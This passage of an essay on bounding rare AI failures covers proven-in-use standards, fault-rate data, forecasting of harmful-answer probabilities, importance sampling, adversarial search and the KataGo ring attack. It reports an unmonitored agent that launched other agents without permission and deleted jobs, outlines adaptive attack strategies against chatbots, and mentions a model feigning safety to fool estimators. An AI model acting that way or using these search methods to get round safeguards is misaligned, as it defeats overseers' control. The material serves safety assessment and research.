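The discovery should also lower confidence in other parts of the record. Anthropic concluded that similar problems it doesn't know about are now more likely. There was already a second problem on the same platforms. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. One of these was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which was exposed for about two weeks without the blocking classifiers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

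### Proven in use

Industrial engineers call their formal version of the clean-record argument *proven in use*. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, lets a company use it to justify an existing component by its operating history. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, Loebl (2013) recalls evaluating one such claim for the US nuclear regulator. A company wanted to use its software in new power reactors and cited four or five decades of operation without a failure.

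The standard sets four safety integrity levels, each with a maximum failure rate. Ladkin and Littlewood give the failure-free history that would support each one, for software that runs continuously:

| Level | Maximum failure probability per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million |
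| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million |

A single copy needs about 34 years to reach level 1 and about 34,000 years to reach level 4. Many copies running together can accumulate the hours much faster. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who has logged 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system and wants to use it at level 3. That record looks like more than three times the history needed for 95% confidence.

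Ladkin and Littlewood reject the argument because the formula holds only if future inputs have the same distribution as past ones, "Not merely similar; but identical." For an operating system, one trial is a whole run from start-up to shutdown, including the order and timing of every input. Almost no run happens twice, and they don't see how anyone could show that future runs will have the same distribution as past ones.

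This demand is too strict if taken literally. A pollster can forecast an election without interviewing every voter, and a bound can cover new conversations as long as they come from the same distribution as the past ones. The standard, as reproduced by Omron, a maker of industrial controls, accepts past conditions that are "the same as, or sufficiently close to" the future ones.

However, "sufficiently close" has to mean very close. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. In that mode, the software gives technicians information about its internal state and stops doing its safety job. The operating history doesn't include this mode, because technicians' sessions don't count as normal operation. A new customer then installs the software in a plant whose inputs differ from the old ones only in that this combination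 occasionally comes up by chance, and the software fails every time it does.

If a fraction δ of future conversations are of a kind that the record never covered, the record can't rule out that all of them will fail, so the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to roughly 3/n + δ. For the record of a billion conversations, a new kind of request that makes up one in a million future conversations raises the bound from 3×10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻⁶, over 300 times higher. An assessor who argues that most of the new conversations will go well needs evidence from outside the record.

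Even the developer may not know which conditions matter. In another case that Ladkin and Littlewood report, a developer assured assessors that its software didn't depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Years of operation with a good signal could not have revealed that dependence.

Standards bodies have been cautious about such claims. A specification from IEC (2016), which publishes the standard, covers proven-in-use claims for existing software only at levels 1 and 2. IEC (2026) has revised its guidance on proven in use for the standard's third edition, on which voting closed in November. The standard sets no requirements for dealing with malicious action outside the analysis of hazards and risks, so proven-in-use arguments mainly concern ordinary use.

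AI models fit these conditions poorly because developers replace them every few months, and each version needs its own count. If the current version accounts for only 10⁸ of the billion conversations, the bound is 3×10⁻⁸. If d is also 0.1, the bound is 3×10⁻⁷, a hundred times weaker than the original figure. If a developer has a billion conversations a year and replaces its model every three months, each version gets at most 250 million, so even with perfect detection the bound can't go below 1.2×10⁻⁸.

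The conditions can also change while the model stays the same. When a developer lets a chatbot send email or run code, the chatbot can face situations that never came up in the old conversations, much like the maintenance mode. Adding memory causes a different problem, because a chatbot that remembers last week's conversations doesn't start each trial from a known initial state, which Ladkin and Littlewood require.

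### What a coarse record leaves out

Many records give the number of failures but not their types. Salako and Muhammad study the effect of this omission in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the worst prior consistent with an assessor's beliefs. Their example is a self-driving car's safety monitor, which either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger.

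The missing detail makes a difference only once there is a failure to classify. Suppose the monitor has made about 900 billion correct decisions, enough to give an assessor 95% confidence in a certain bound, and then fails once. An assessor who knows what kind of failure it was needs about ten trillion more correct decisions to regain that confidence. One who knows only that a failure occurred would calculate a figure about a thousand times smaller and would trust the monitor far too soon.

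In one version, the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor makes only one kind of mistake. Under the worst prior, a good monitor might raise an occasional false alarm but never miss a danger. One missed danger would then prove that the monitor isn't good, and no amount of further success would restore confidence in it. If the log recorded only "one failure", the assessor wouldn't know which kind it was, and could be too optimistic even with the most cautious method available. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every combination of failure types that fits the log, and using the lowest.

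An AI developer with no catastrophes on record will usually have had many smaller failures. If it logs only how many there were, readers can't tell how serious each one was. "Twelve safety violations" could mean twelve rude answers, or eleven rude answers and one attempt to switch off a monitor.

### Why near misses can be more useful than a zero

A catastrophe usually requires several things to go wrong together. In a *near miss*, some of them go wrong but something prevents the harm. Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so developers can count them and study their causes.

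Suppose the model wrote dangerous weapons advice in 400 of the billion conversations, and a filter stopped it every time. That count alone doesn't improve the bound, because by the rule of three, a filter that stopped 400 out of 400 could still miss 3 in 400, which again allows three failures a year. But the developer has 400 real examples to test the filter on. If testers write 100,000 variations and the filter misses ten of them, the expected number of failures is 400 × 1/10,000 = 0.04 a year, or one every 25 years. That is about 4×10⁻¹¹ per conversation, about 75 times lower than the bound from the clean record.

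This estimate has a weakness, because all 400 examples are ones the filter caught, and the advice it misses may look different. Counting near misses is still useful, because if the number jumps from eight a week to 80 after an update, the developer will know within days, while the count of catastrophes is still zero.

Small failures can also reveal that nobody was watching. Zvi describes a case from Anthropic's August report. An employee whose AI use wasn't monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which ran without monitoring and without asking for permission. Anthropic noticed only because the agent deleted a number of other jobs, apparently by accident. If it hadn't, the cluster's record would have shown no incidents, and the gap in monitoring might still exist. Anthropic has since announced in *Improving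 our alignment and security efforts* that it is extending its monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

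## How to forecast rare failures as ordinary use grows

A developer can learn something about the failures that heavier use will reveal, even with no near misses to count. Claim 2, that failures will stay rare as use grows, depends on failures so unlikely that nobody has encountered them yet. A failure that one user would encounter once in a thousand years would happen about eleven times a day among four million users.

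### Faults that take 5,000 years to appear

The classic measurements of rare failures come from IBM software of the 1970s. Edward Adams examined every failure that customers reported in nine of IBM's most widely used products over several years, traced each one to its underlying fault, and published the results in 1984. For each fault, he estimated how long one customer would have to run the software, on average, before the fault caused a failure. He could estimate intervals of thousands of years because many customers ran the same products, and IBM knew how much they ran them because it charged by machine usage.

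Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, reproduce his figures. Averaged over the nine products, they are:

| Average running time before one customer meets the fault | Share of all faults | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
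| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The pattern hardly varied between products. The rarest class made up between 31% and 34% of the faults in every one of them.

If a product has 1,000 faults in these proportions, a single machine that runs all year will fail about 8.4 times. The 616 faults in the top two rows cause only one failure every four years, so removing them all would lower the failure rate by 2.9%. Removing the 14 faults in the bottom two rows instead would lower it by 54%. This is why *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) calls the number of errors in a program irrelevant and misleading as a guide to its reliability.

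Suppose the engineers have fixed everything except the 616 rarest faults. A customer with one machine has a 78% chance of getting through the first year without a failure and may well conclude that the software is perfect. But if 10,000 customers run it, they will have about 2,450 failures a year in total. Each 5,000-year fault causes two of these, so repairing one lowers the next year's total from 2,450 to 2,448. The remaining failures come from hundreds of faults that each cause only a few, so repairing the faults one at a time barely changes overall reliability.

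Adams concluded that most of the benefit of repairs comes from fixing a few common faults that customers find early. Since a repair can introduce a new fault, he thought that once a product had been in use for hundreds of months, the typical customer should usually wait for a problem before installing a fix. This advice is sensible when a failure loses an afternoon's work, but not when it could be catastrophic. Adams's table gives every failure equal weight, and a fault that could kill thousands is worth removing even if one customer would encounter it only once in 5,000 years.

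The table's percentage columns for faults and failures are easy to confuse. The rarest third of faults causes less than 1% of the failures. *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005) notes that a third of the reports concerned faults too rare for statistical testing to find, but its inference that testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of failures does not fit these figures.

The data are also old and limited. The software researcher Derek Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls the data set tiny but says it is one of the few public ones that include usage. An experiment described in *Software reliability*, which ran programs repeatedly on independently generated inputs, also found that the failure rates of individual errors vary widely. Adams could include only faults that someone had encountered and reported. The number of faults that nobody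 has encountered must be estimated separately, and fuzzing researchers have developed methods for this.

### What a test can measure when nothing goes wrong

A language model doesn't have separate faults that engineers can date and count, but its rare failures are easier to study because it chooses each word partly at random. This means it can answer the same query differently each time. A query it politely refused yesterday might get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries.

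*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that the model produces the unwanted behaviour when it answers the query once. A tester can estimate this by sending the same query many times and measuring how often the behaviour appears. If the tester cares about one exact sentence, they can find its probability with less computation by multiplying together the probabilities that the model gives to each successive word.

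Elicitation probabilities make a test with no failures much more informative. Two models may both answer 1,000 test queries without a harmful reply. But if the worst query has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 for the first model and one in a trillion for the second, the first is much closer to failing.

Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to define three measures of risk for n queries:

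- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above some threshold, such as 50%. It picks out queries that produce the behaviour routinely.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers every query once. If the elicitation probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, it equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

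Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is dangerous. If people send 100,000 queries and each has a one in 50,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 86%. A reviewer checking the queries one by one would find none that looked worse than the rest.

### Extrapolating from the ten worst queries

All three measures depend mostly on the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a small test contains few of those. A test of 1,000 queries will probably not include a kind of query that turns up once in 100,000. Jones and colleagues therefore look at how the highest probabilities rise within the test and assume they keep rising in the same way.

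They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural logarithms. The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so extending a straight line through the scores cannot produce a probability above 1.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of very large or very small observations. It shows that under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the pattern known as the Gumbel distribution. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

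log S(ψ) = aψ + b

with a negative slope a. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test by ordinary least squares. To find the score that one query in n will exceed, they set S(ψ) to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. The last step is to turn this score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

They chose the Gumbel pattern by analogy. When developers train language models with more computing power, the logarithm of prediction error falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of computing power. Taking the worst of a growing number of queries is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar line. The analogy makes the assumption plausible, but the evidence for it has to come from checking forecasts.

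Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries about a nerve agent and gets no harmful answers. The developer then measures each query's elicitation probability. The highest is one in 10,000, the tenth highest is one in 100 million, and the eight between them lie on the line that joins the two. The fit gives a slope of about −3.32 and b of about −14.28.

| One query in | reaches an elicitation probability of | Score | Source |
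|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00000001 | −2.91 | test |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | −2.22 | test |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | −1.53 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | −0.83 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.32 | −0.14 | forecast |

Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.69 to the score. In a deployment with 100,000 such queries, the worst query would get a harmful answer about once in ten tries. The same line also gives the behaviour frequency, with one query in 5.4 million expected to get a harmful answer at least half the time.

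To get the aggregate risk, the developer adds up the elicitation probabilities along the whole fitted line. This gives an average of about 0.57 harmful answers in 100,000 queries, and a 44% chance of at least one. Yet with one answer per query, more than 99% of 1,000-query tests would have produced no harmful answers. For such a test, the rule of three would give an upper bound of three harmful answers per 1,000 queries, while the fitted line gives an estimate of one in 175,000.

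The estimate is far more useful than the bound if the line is right, but it relies on only ten points. If the tenth-highest probability had been one in 500,000 instead of one in 100 million, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries would have been about 1% rather than 10%. A higher probability for the tenth query lowers the forecast because it narrows the gap between the tenth and the first, which suggests that the probabilities rise more slowly with scale.

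### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues forecast whether models would give out information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 queries about each, and discarded any query that already contained the key piece of the answer. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, for two Claude models and their untuned base versions.

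Among misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% were within a factor of 10 of the true risk. Across all the settings, 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk were that close.

The researchers compared their method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal curve to all the test results, including the many harmless queries in the middle. The simpler method underestimated worst-query risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their own. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer too confident. The difference was even larger for behaviour frequency, where their forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average and the log-normal forecasts by a factor of at least 2,000.

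The average error for worst-query risk was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, which is less reassuring than the 72%. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the 28% that missed must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Most of the probabilities in this experiment were tiny, so even these misses rarely meant confusing a safe query with a very dangerous one. But a developer with a single forecast can't tell whether it is one of the misses. With larger tests of 1,000 queries, the average error fell to about 1.3 orders of magnitude.

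These results mostly concern the chance that a model writes one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 full answers per query and looked for a key term anywhere in them. The highest elicitation probabilities again rose roughly along a line in many cases, though with more noise. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would produce an answer containing the term more than half the time.

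Another experiment is closer to ordinary use because nobody tried to get a harmful answer. Developers often give a model standing instructions, for example to act as a cheerful sales assistant, and some instructions may make it behave worse. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of such instructions and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. The advantage was smaller in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had led to a bad choice, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18. A model's choice between two written options may differ from what it does with real tools.

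All of these forecasts covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean covering a deployment a million times larger. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, and point out that the line on a logarithmic plot would only need to be a little longer, but no one has checked the forecasts at that scale. In one of their experiments, the forecasts tended to overestimate slightly, and the overestimate grew as they extrapolated further.

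### Sampling rare answers cheaply

The most direct way to measure an elicitation probability is to sample many answers to the query and count the harmful ones, but this also takes the most compute. If a query gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, a decent estimate requires tens of thousands of answers to that one query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that takes less compute.

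They first tested whether a model that rarely gives a harmful answer on one try will give one over many tries. They put 313 openly harmful requests to five small models with safety training, without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at every step, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74% got at least one. For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The number of answers could also change how the models ranked. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with a few answers per request, but less safe after 1,000.

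Another AI model judged which answers were harmful. Even if it wrongly flagged only one harmless answer in 10,000, a request that never gets a harmful answer would still have a 63% chance of at least one flag across 10,000 answers. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, which could push estimates either way.

Their lower-compute method uses *importance sampling*. They make a second version of the model that is much more likely to give harmful answers, sample from it, and then correct for the difference between the two versions. To make the second version, they compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, take the average difference, and add some of it to the model's activity as it writes.

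Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer with probability one in 100,000, and the unsafe version gives it with probability one in ten. A thousand answers from the original would probably include no examples, while a thousand from the unsafe version would include about 100. Each of those 100 counts as 1/10,000 of an answer, because the original is 10,000 times less likely to write it. Together they add up to 0.01, and dividing by the 1,000 answers sampled gives one in 100,000, the original model's probability.

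The correction works well only if the unsafe version gives the same kinds of harmful answers as the original. If the original occasionally explains a theft in a poem and the unsafe version almost never does, a small sample will probably miss those poems and the estimate will be too low. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by blending the two versions at each word and by letting the original take over after the first part of an answer. They then choose the blend that should give the most stable estimates.

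This method matched estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. However, the ordinary estimates used for comparison were based on only 10,000 answers per request. The method sometimes gives much smaller estimates, such as five in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4, and 10,000 answers are too few to confirm them.

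Small changes in wording greatly changed the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 of the requests, none of them meant as a trick. Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when asked how xenophobic beliefs can be "most potently spread". That was the worst of the 25 paraphrases, but as use grows, people will also phrase the same request in more ways. Among a million people who want to know the same thing, some will happen on the worst wording without trying.

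Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst case among unseen queries. They measured 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases and predicted the results for the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the task was much easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The unseen set was only a little over twice as large as the measured one, and because the split was random, both sets probably contained paraphrases of the same requests.

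The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so usually only the developer can use it. Angell and colleagues haven't yet tried it on models that reason before answering, on long conversations, or on a realistic mix of everyday queries. They did test 40 harmless questions that might lead a model to flatter the user or make things up, and importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling in every comparison. The natural next step for a developer with a billion clean conversations would be to apply the method to a random sample of them.

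### Estimating a catastrophe without producing one

Even an unsafe version of the model may never produce an example of the worst failures. The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability of such a failure from the network's structure, without finding any input that causes it.

Its simplest illustration uses an automatic detector that flags an action as catastrophic only if 20 measurements are all too high. Researchers look inside the model for the feature that drives each measurement up. If each feature is active for one input in 100, and the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active together is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling.

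This calculation relies on independence, as the calculations for redundant flight software did. If all 20 features respond to the same kind of request, they may all be active on one input in 100, in which case the estimate is too low by 38 orders of magnitude. Most of the difficulty is in noticing such connections.

The Center's basic procedure describes the inputs as a probability distribution, then approximates how each layer of the network, from first to last, changes that distribution. The estimated probability of a catastrophe is the probability that the final distribution assigns to it. In one version, the approximation at each layer keeps only the averages of the network's internal values and how they vary together.

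The Center considers this layer-by-layer procedure fundamentally flawed, partly because it discards information about how the network computed each value. Suppose one layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no property of the input, and the next layer calculates it again and checks that the two answers agree. The answers always agree, but the procedure has no record that they come from the same calculation, so it models them as two independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of agreement.

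It is also computationally infeasible to make an accurate estimate for an arbitrary network, but the Center hopes that a rough one will often be enough. A model that was only pretending to be safe would sometimes misjudge its situation and act on its real aims. Even if it did so only once in a trillion times, its probability of catastrophe would be much higher than an honest model's, because an honest model is very unlikely to arrive at a complex plan by accident.

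Progress so far has been on much simpler problems. The first experiments, in the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate how often a small language model would produce a particular unlikely word next. The Center's own methods did not beat importance sampling, but methods that use the model's internals did beat plain random sampling, according to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the work.

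The Alignment Research Center then narrowed its aim. Eric Neyman's *ARC progress update* (2025) describes reorienting its research around doing better than random sampling at understanding what networks produce. The Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports estimates significantly more accurate than sampling for simple, wide networks with random weights, and also demonstrates estimates of low probabilities. These networks are untrained, so they contain none of the learned structure that would make a real model dangerous.

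*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the Alignment Research Center's longer-term plan, which is to build an estimator that a model can't fool and then train the model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably low. Nobody can currently use this approach to estimate how often a deployed chatbot will fail catastrophically.

### The assumption behind the forecasts

Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the deployment queries come from one distribution, so that deployment brings more queries but no new kinds. They also assume that a refusal doesn't change what people who want harmful answers ask next. Neither assumption is safe for long, because people find new uses for a model as they learn what it can do, and attackers adapt to its refusals.

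A small share of new queries can add more to the forecast failure rate than all other queries combined, as it can to the bound from a clean record. In the nerve agent example, if 1% of queries were of a new kind that gets a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries, the overall rate of harmful answers would nearly triple.

A developer can partly deal with this by drawing the test queries from recent use, or from a small trial before release, and repeating the forecast as use changes. Each forecast then has less far to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability as a live warning sign. If the highest probability in each week's sample rises from one in a million to one in 1,000 over two months, the developer can act before anyone receives a harmful answer.

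Testers could also construct bad queries instead of waiting for them to turn up in a sample. Jones and colleagues point out that this can make ordinary use look safer or riskier than it is. An optimiser may miss a failure that users will meet, or it may find a string so odd that no ordinary user would type it, though an attacker could.

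## How deliberate search changes the odds

Someone who wants the model to fail can choose conversations that ordinary users almost never have. An exact inequality relates that person's chance of success to the ordinary failure rate. It shows that a clean record places only a weak limit on that chance if the person can type anything.

### Two distributions, one set of triggers

Let D be the distribution of ordinary inputs, Q the distribution of inputs that a searcher tries, and F the set of all triggers. Then D(F) is the chance that an ordinary input is a trigger, and Q(F) is the chance that one of the searcher's inputs is. F is the same in both cases because ordinary users and the searcher use the same model.

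By the rule of three, a year with a billion conversations and no failures gives 95% confidence that D(F) is at most 3×10⁻⁹. This alone puts no limit on Q(F). For a searcher who already knows one trigger and types it, Q(F) is 1, however small D(F) is.

To limit Q(F), we need a cap on how much more likely the searcher can make any given input. Suppose no input is more than c times as likely under Q as under D, so that Q(x) ≤ c·D(x) for every input x. Adding this up over all the triggers gives

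Q(F) ≤ c·D(F)

The same inequality holds for the chance of failure per try if a trigger works only some of the time.

If c is a million, Q(F) is at most 3×10⁻³ per try. A searcher with exactly this chance would succeed within ten tries about 3% of the time and within a thousand tries about 95% of the time. The real chance may be far lower, but the record can't rule out a chance this high.

Suppose one ordinary conversation in ten is in a certain language, one in ten includes a long document, and so on for six independent features. Only one ordinary conversation in a million has all six, so a searcher who always chooses just these six features makes every such conversation a million times more likely.

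Once c passes about 330 million, the bound on Q(F) exceeds 1, so the record no longer limits Q(F). A searcher who can type free text can pass that threshold with a single message. Always sending the same message x multiplies its probability by 1/D(x), so any message that ordinary users send word for word less than once in 330 million conversations is enough. Most messages longer than a sentence or two are that rare.

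For some systems, c is small. Suppose a bank's telephone assistant accepts one choice from a menu of 50, and callers pick the least popular choice once in a thousand calls. A searcher can make a choice at most a thousand times as likely as it already is, so c is at most 1,000, and a billion failure-free calls limit the searcher's chance of causing a failure to 3×10⁻⁶ per try. Callers have already tried even the least popular choice about a million times. But if the assistant remembers earlier choices and a trigger takes six in a row, c could be as high as 10¹⁸, and the record would put no limit on the searcher's chance.

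### Twelve conditions

The inequality treats c as fixed, but a searcher who learns from earlier tries can raise it. Suppose a trigger has twelve independent conditions, each of which an ordinary conversation meets one time in ten. All twelve occur together in one of every 10¹² conversations on average. At a billion conversations a year, ordinary users would take an average of a thousand years to hit the trigger, and the first year's record would have a 99.9% chance of being clean.

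Now suppose a searcher can tell when a try meets one more condition, and then keeps what worked and varies something else. Each condition takes about ten tries to find, so all twelve take about 120. At the start, c is 1 because the first try is no better than an ordinary user's. Each condition found multiplies c by ten, so c reaches a million after six conditions and 10¹² after all twelve.

The signal can be much coarser than this and still help enormously:

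| The searcher sees progress after every | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| 1 condition | 120 |
| 2 conditions | 600 |
| 3 conditions | 4,000 |
| 4 conditions | 30,000 |
| 6 conditions | 2 million |
| 12 conditions (only the failure itself) | 1 trillion |

A script that sends one message every three seconds can make 30,000 tries in about a day. In the last row, the searcher's odds are the same as in ordinary use. If each condition is a choice among ten equally common options, keeping a list of the combinations already tried would only halve the trillion tries.

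Anything that changes as the searcher gets closer can serve as the signal. The bolt of the blank-key lock gave a little when the burglar moved the handle. A chatbot may give a vague answer where it used to refuse, and a coverage-guided fuzzer keeps any input that makes a program run new code. Searchers who use such signals also do better in practice. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that adaptive attacks clearly outperformed 50,000 non-adaptive ones.

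In a real search, unlike in the example, meeting one condition may undo another, and apparent progress may lead nowhere. We therefore need experiments to measure how much search improves on chance.

### Robots that rarely fall

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues compared random testing with deliberate search on two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a car round a racetrack and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body and failed if the body fell. For each run, or episode, the tester could choose only the shape of the track or the humanoid's starting pose.

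Random testing drew these starting points from their ordinary distribution. The adversarial tester first trained a small neural network to predict how likely each starting point was to end in failure. It then drew many ordinary starting points, ran the agent from the one with the highest prediction, and repeated this until the agent failed. These are the medians for five agents of each kind:

| Agent | Episodes to find a failure by random testing | Episodes by adversarial search | Speed-up |
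|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

For the humanoid, random testing needed 77 hours on average to find one fall. The search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

A humanoid that falls once in 110,000 episodes has a 91% chance of getting through a random test of 10,000 episodes without a fall. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, a tester would need about 330,000 episodes, more than the researchers used to train the agent.

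Clean records also made agents of very different reliability look the same. When the researchers used random testing to compare 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 never fell, so the tester had no basis for choosing among them. The adversarial method ranked the versions by estimated risk, and the one it selected was more than three times as reliable as the one a tester would pick using random testing.

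The predictor needed examples of failure to learn from, but the fully trained humanoid rarely failed. Uesato and colleagues therefore used earlier versions of the same agent, which fell much more often during training. This works only if the weaker versions fail in related ways. If they do, a searcher who finds no failures in a new system can practise on an older one. An attacker could study a developer's previous AI model, which the public may have used for a year, to learn where to look for failures in its successor.

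This was a mild form of search, since the tester only used starting points that could have come up by chance. Choosing the best of n ordinary inputs makes any particular input at most n times as likely to be selected as it would be in a single random draw, so c is at most n. For a speed-up of 3,100, the tester must therefore have used the predictor to compare at least 3,100 starting points for each episode. This took little computing because a prediction requires far less than running the simulation. The limit on c does not apply to an attacker who can write new inputs.

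The researchers also used importance sampling to estimate the ordinary failure rate from their search. Their method needed 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the humanoid's true rate with 95% reliability, while random testing needed 510,000. Without this correction, search results can't be used to estimate the ordinary failure rate. *CART* (2026), which compares adaptive testing of language models with replaying a fixed set of test cases, warns that the amount of testing in each risk category shows where the search was concentrated, not how common the problem is.

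Researchers have since brought guided sampling to language models. Angell and colleagues used an unsafe version of a model in place of the early humanoids. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a second model. It starts many answers with the original model and regularly shifts its sampling to the partial answers that seem most likely to end in the rare event, based on the model's internal activity. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead describes a method that follows gradients through that internal activity, partly because text is made of discrete words, which a program can't adjust by small amounts.

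### How a weak player beat KataGo

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a test case with a long public record. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. David Wu developed KataGo and published it in 2019. It learned by playing against itself, and by late 2022 its strongest version had trained on about 57 million games. Professionals and amateurs had used it for years to practise and to analyse their games, and it played far better than any human.

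Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. They expected this to be hard. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR.AI, explains that they chose Go because a Go program is designed mainly to withstand an opponent.

The attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to the numbers inside the network. It began with random settings and would have lost almost every game against the full-strength version, which would have taught it little. So the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo that didn't look ahead. Whenever it won more than half its games, they moved it on to a stronger opponent, and they later raised the threshold to three-quarters. Each move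 to a stronger opponent corresponds to learning, in the twelve-condition example, that one more condition has been met.

The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, but the trick worked only when KataGo looked ahead little or not at all. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired version.

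They ran the search again against the repaired program and found a different weakness. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

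The search took 14% of KataGo's training compute and about a million games, under 2% of the number KataGo had played. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited either weakness in three years of public use. The attacker plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. Someone trying to play well has little reason to play that way, so games against strong opponents were a poor substitute for a deliberate search.

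The weakness was much harder to find than to use. A Go expert on the team studied the attacking program's games and learned to play its method himself. He then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of their online games, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Without further training, the attacking program also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had played before. A closed system's clean record can therefore stop being good evidence of its safety after someone searches an open system for weaknesses.

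### Repairs that stop only the old attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it with 0.08% of games starting from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker had lost all 50 games against a version of KataGo that examined only 32 positions per move. But after more training, the attacker won 47% of games against that version when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

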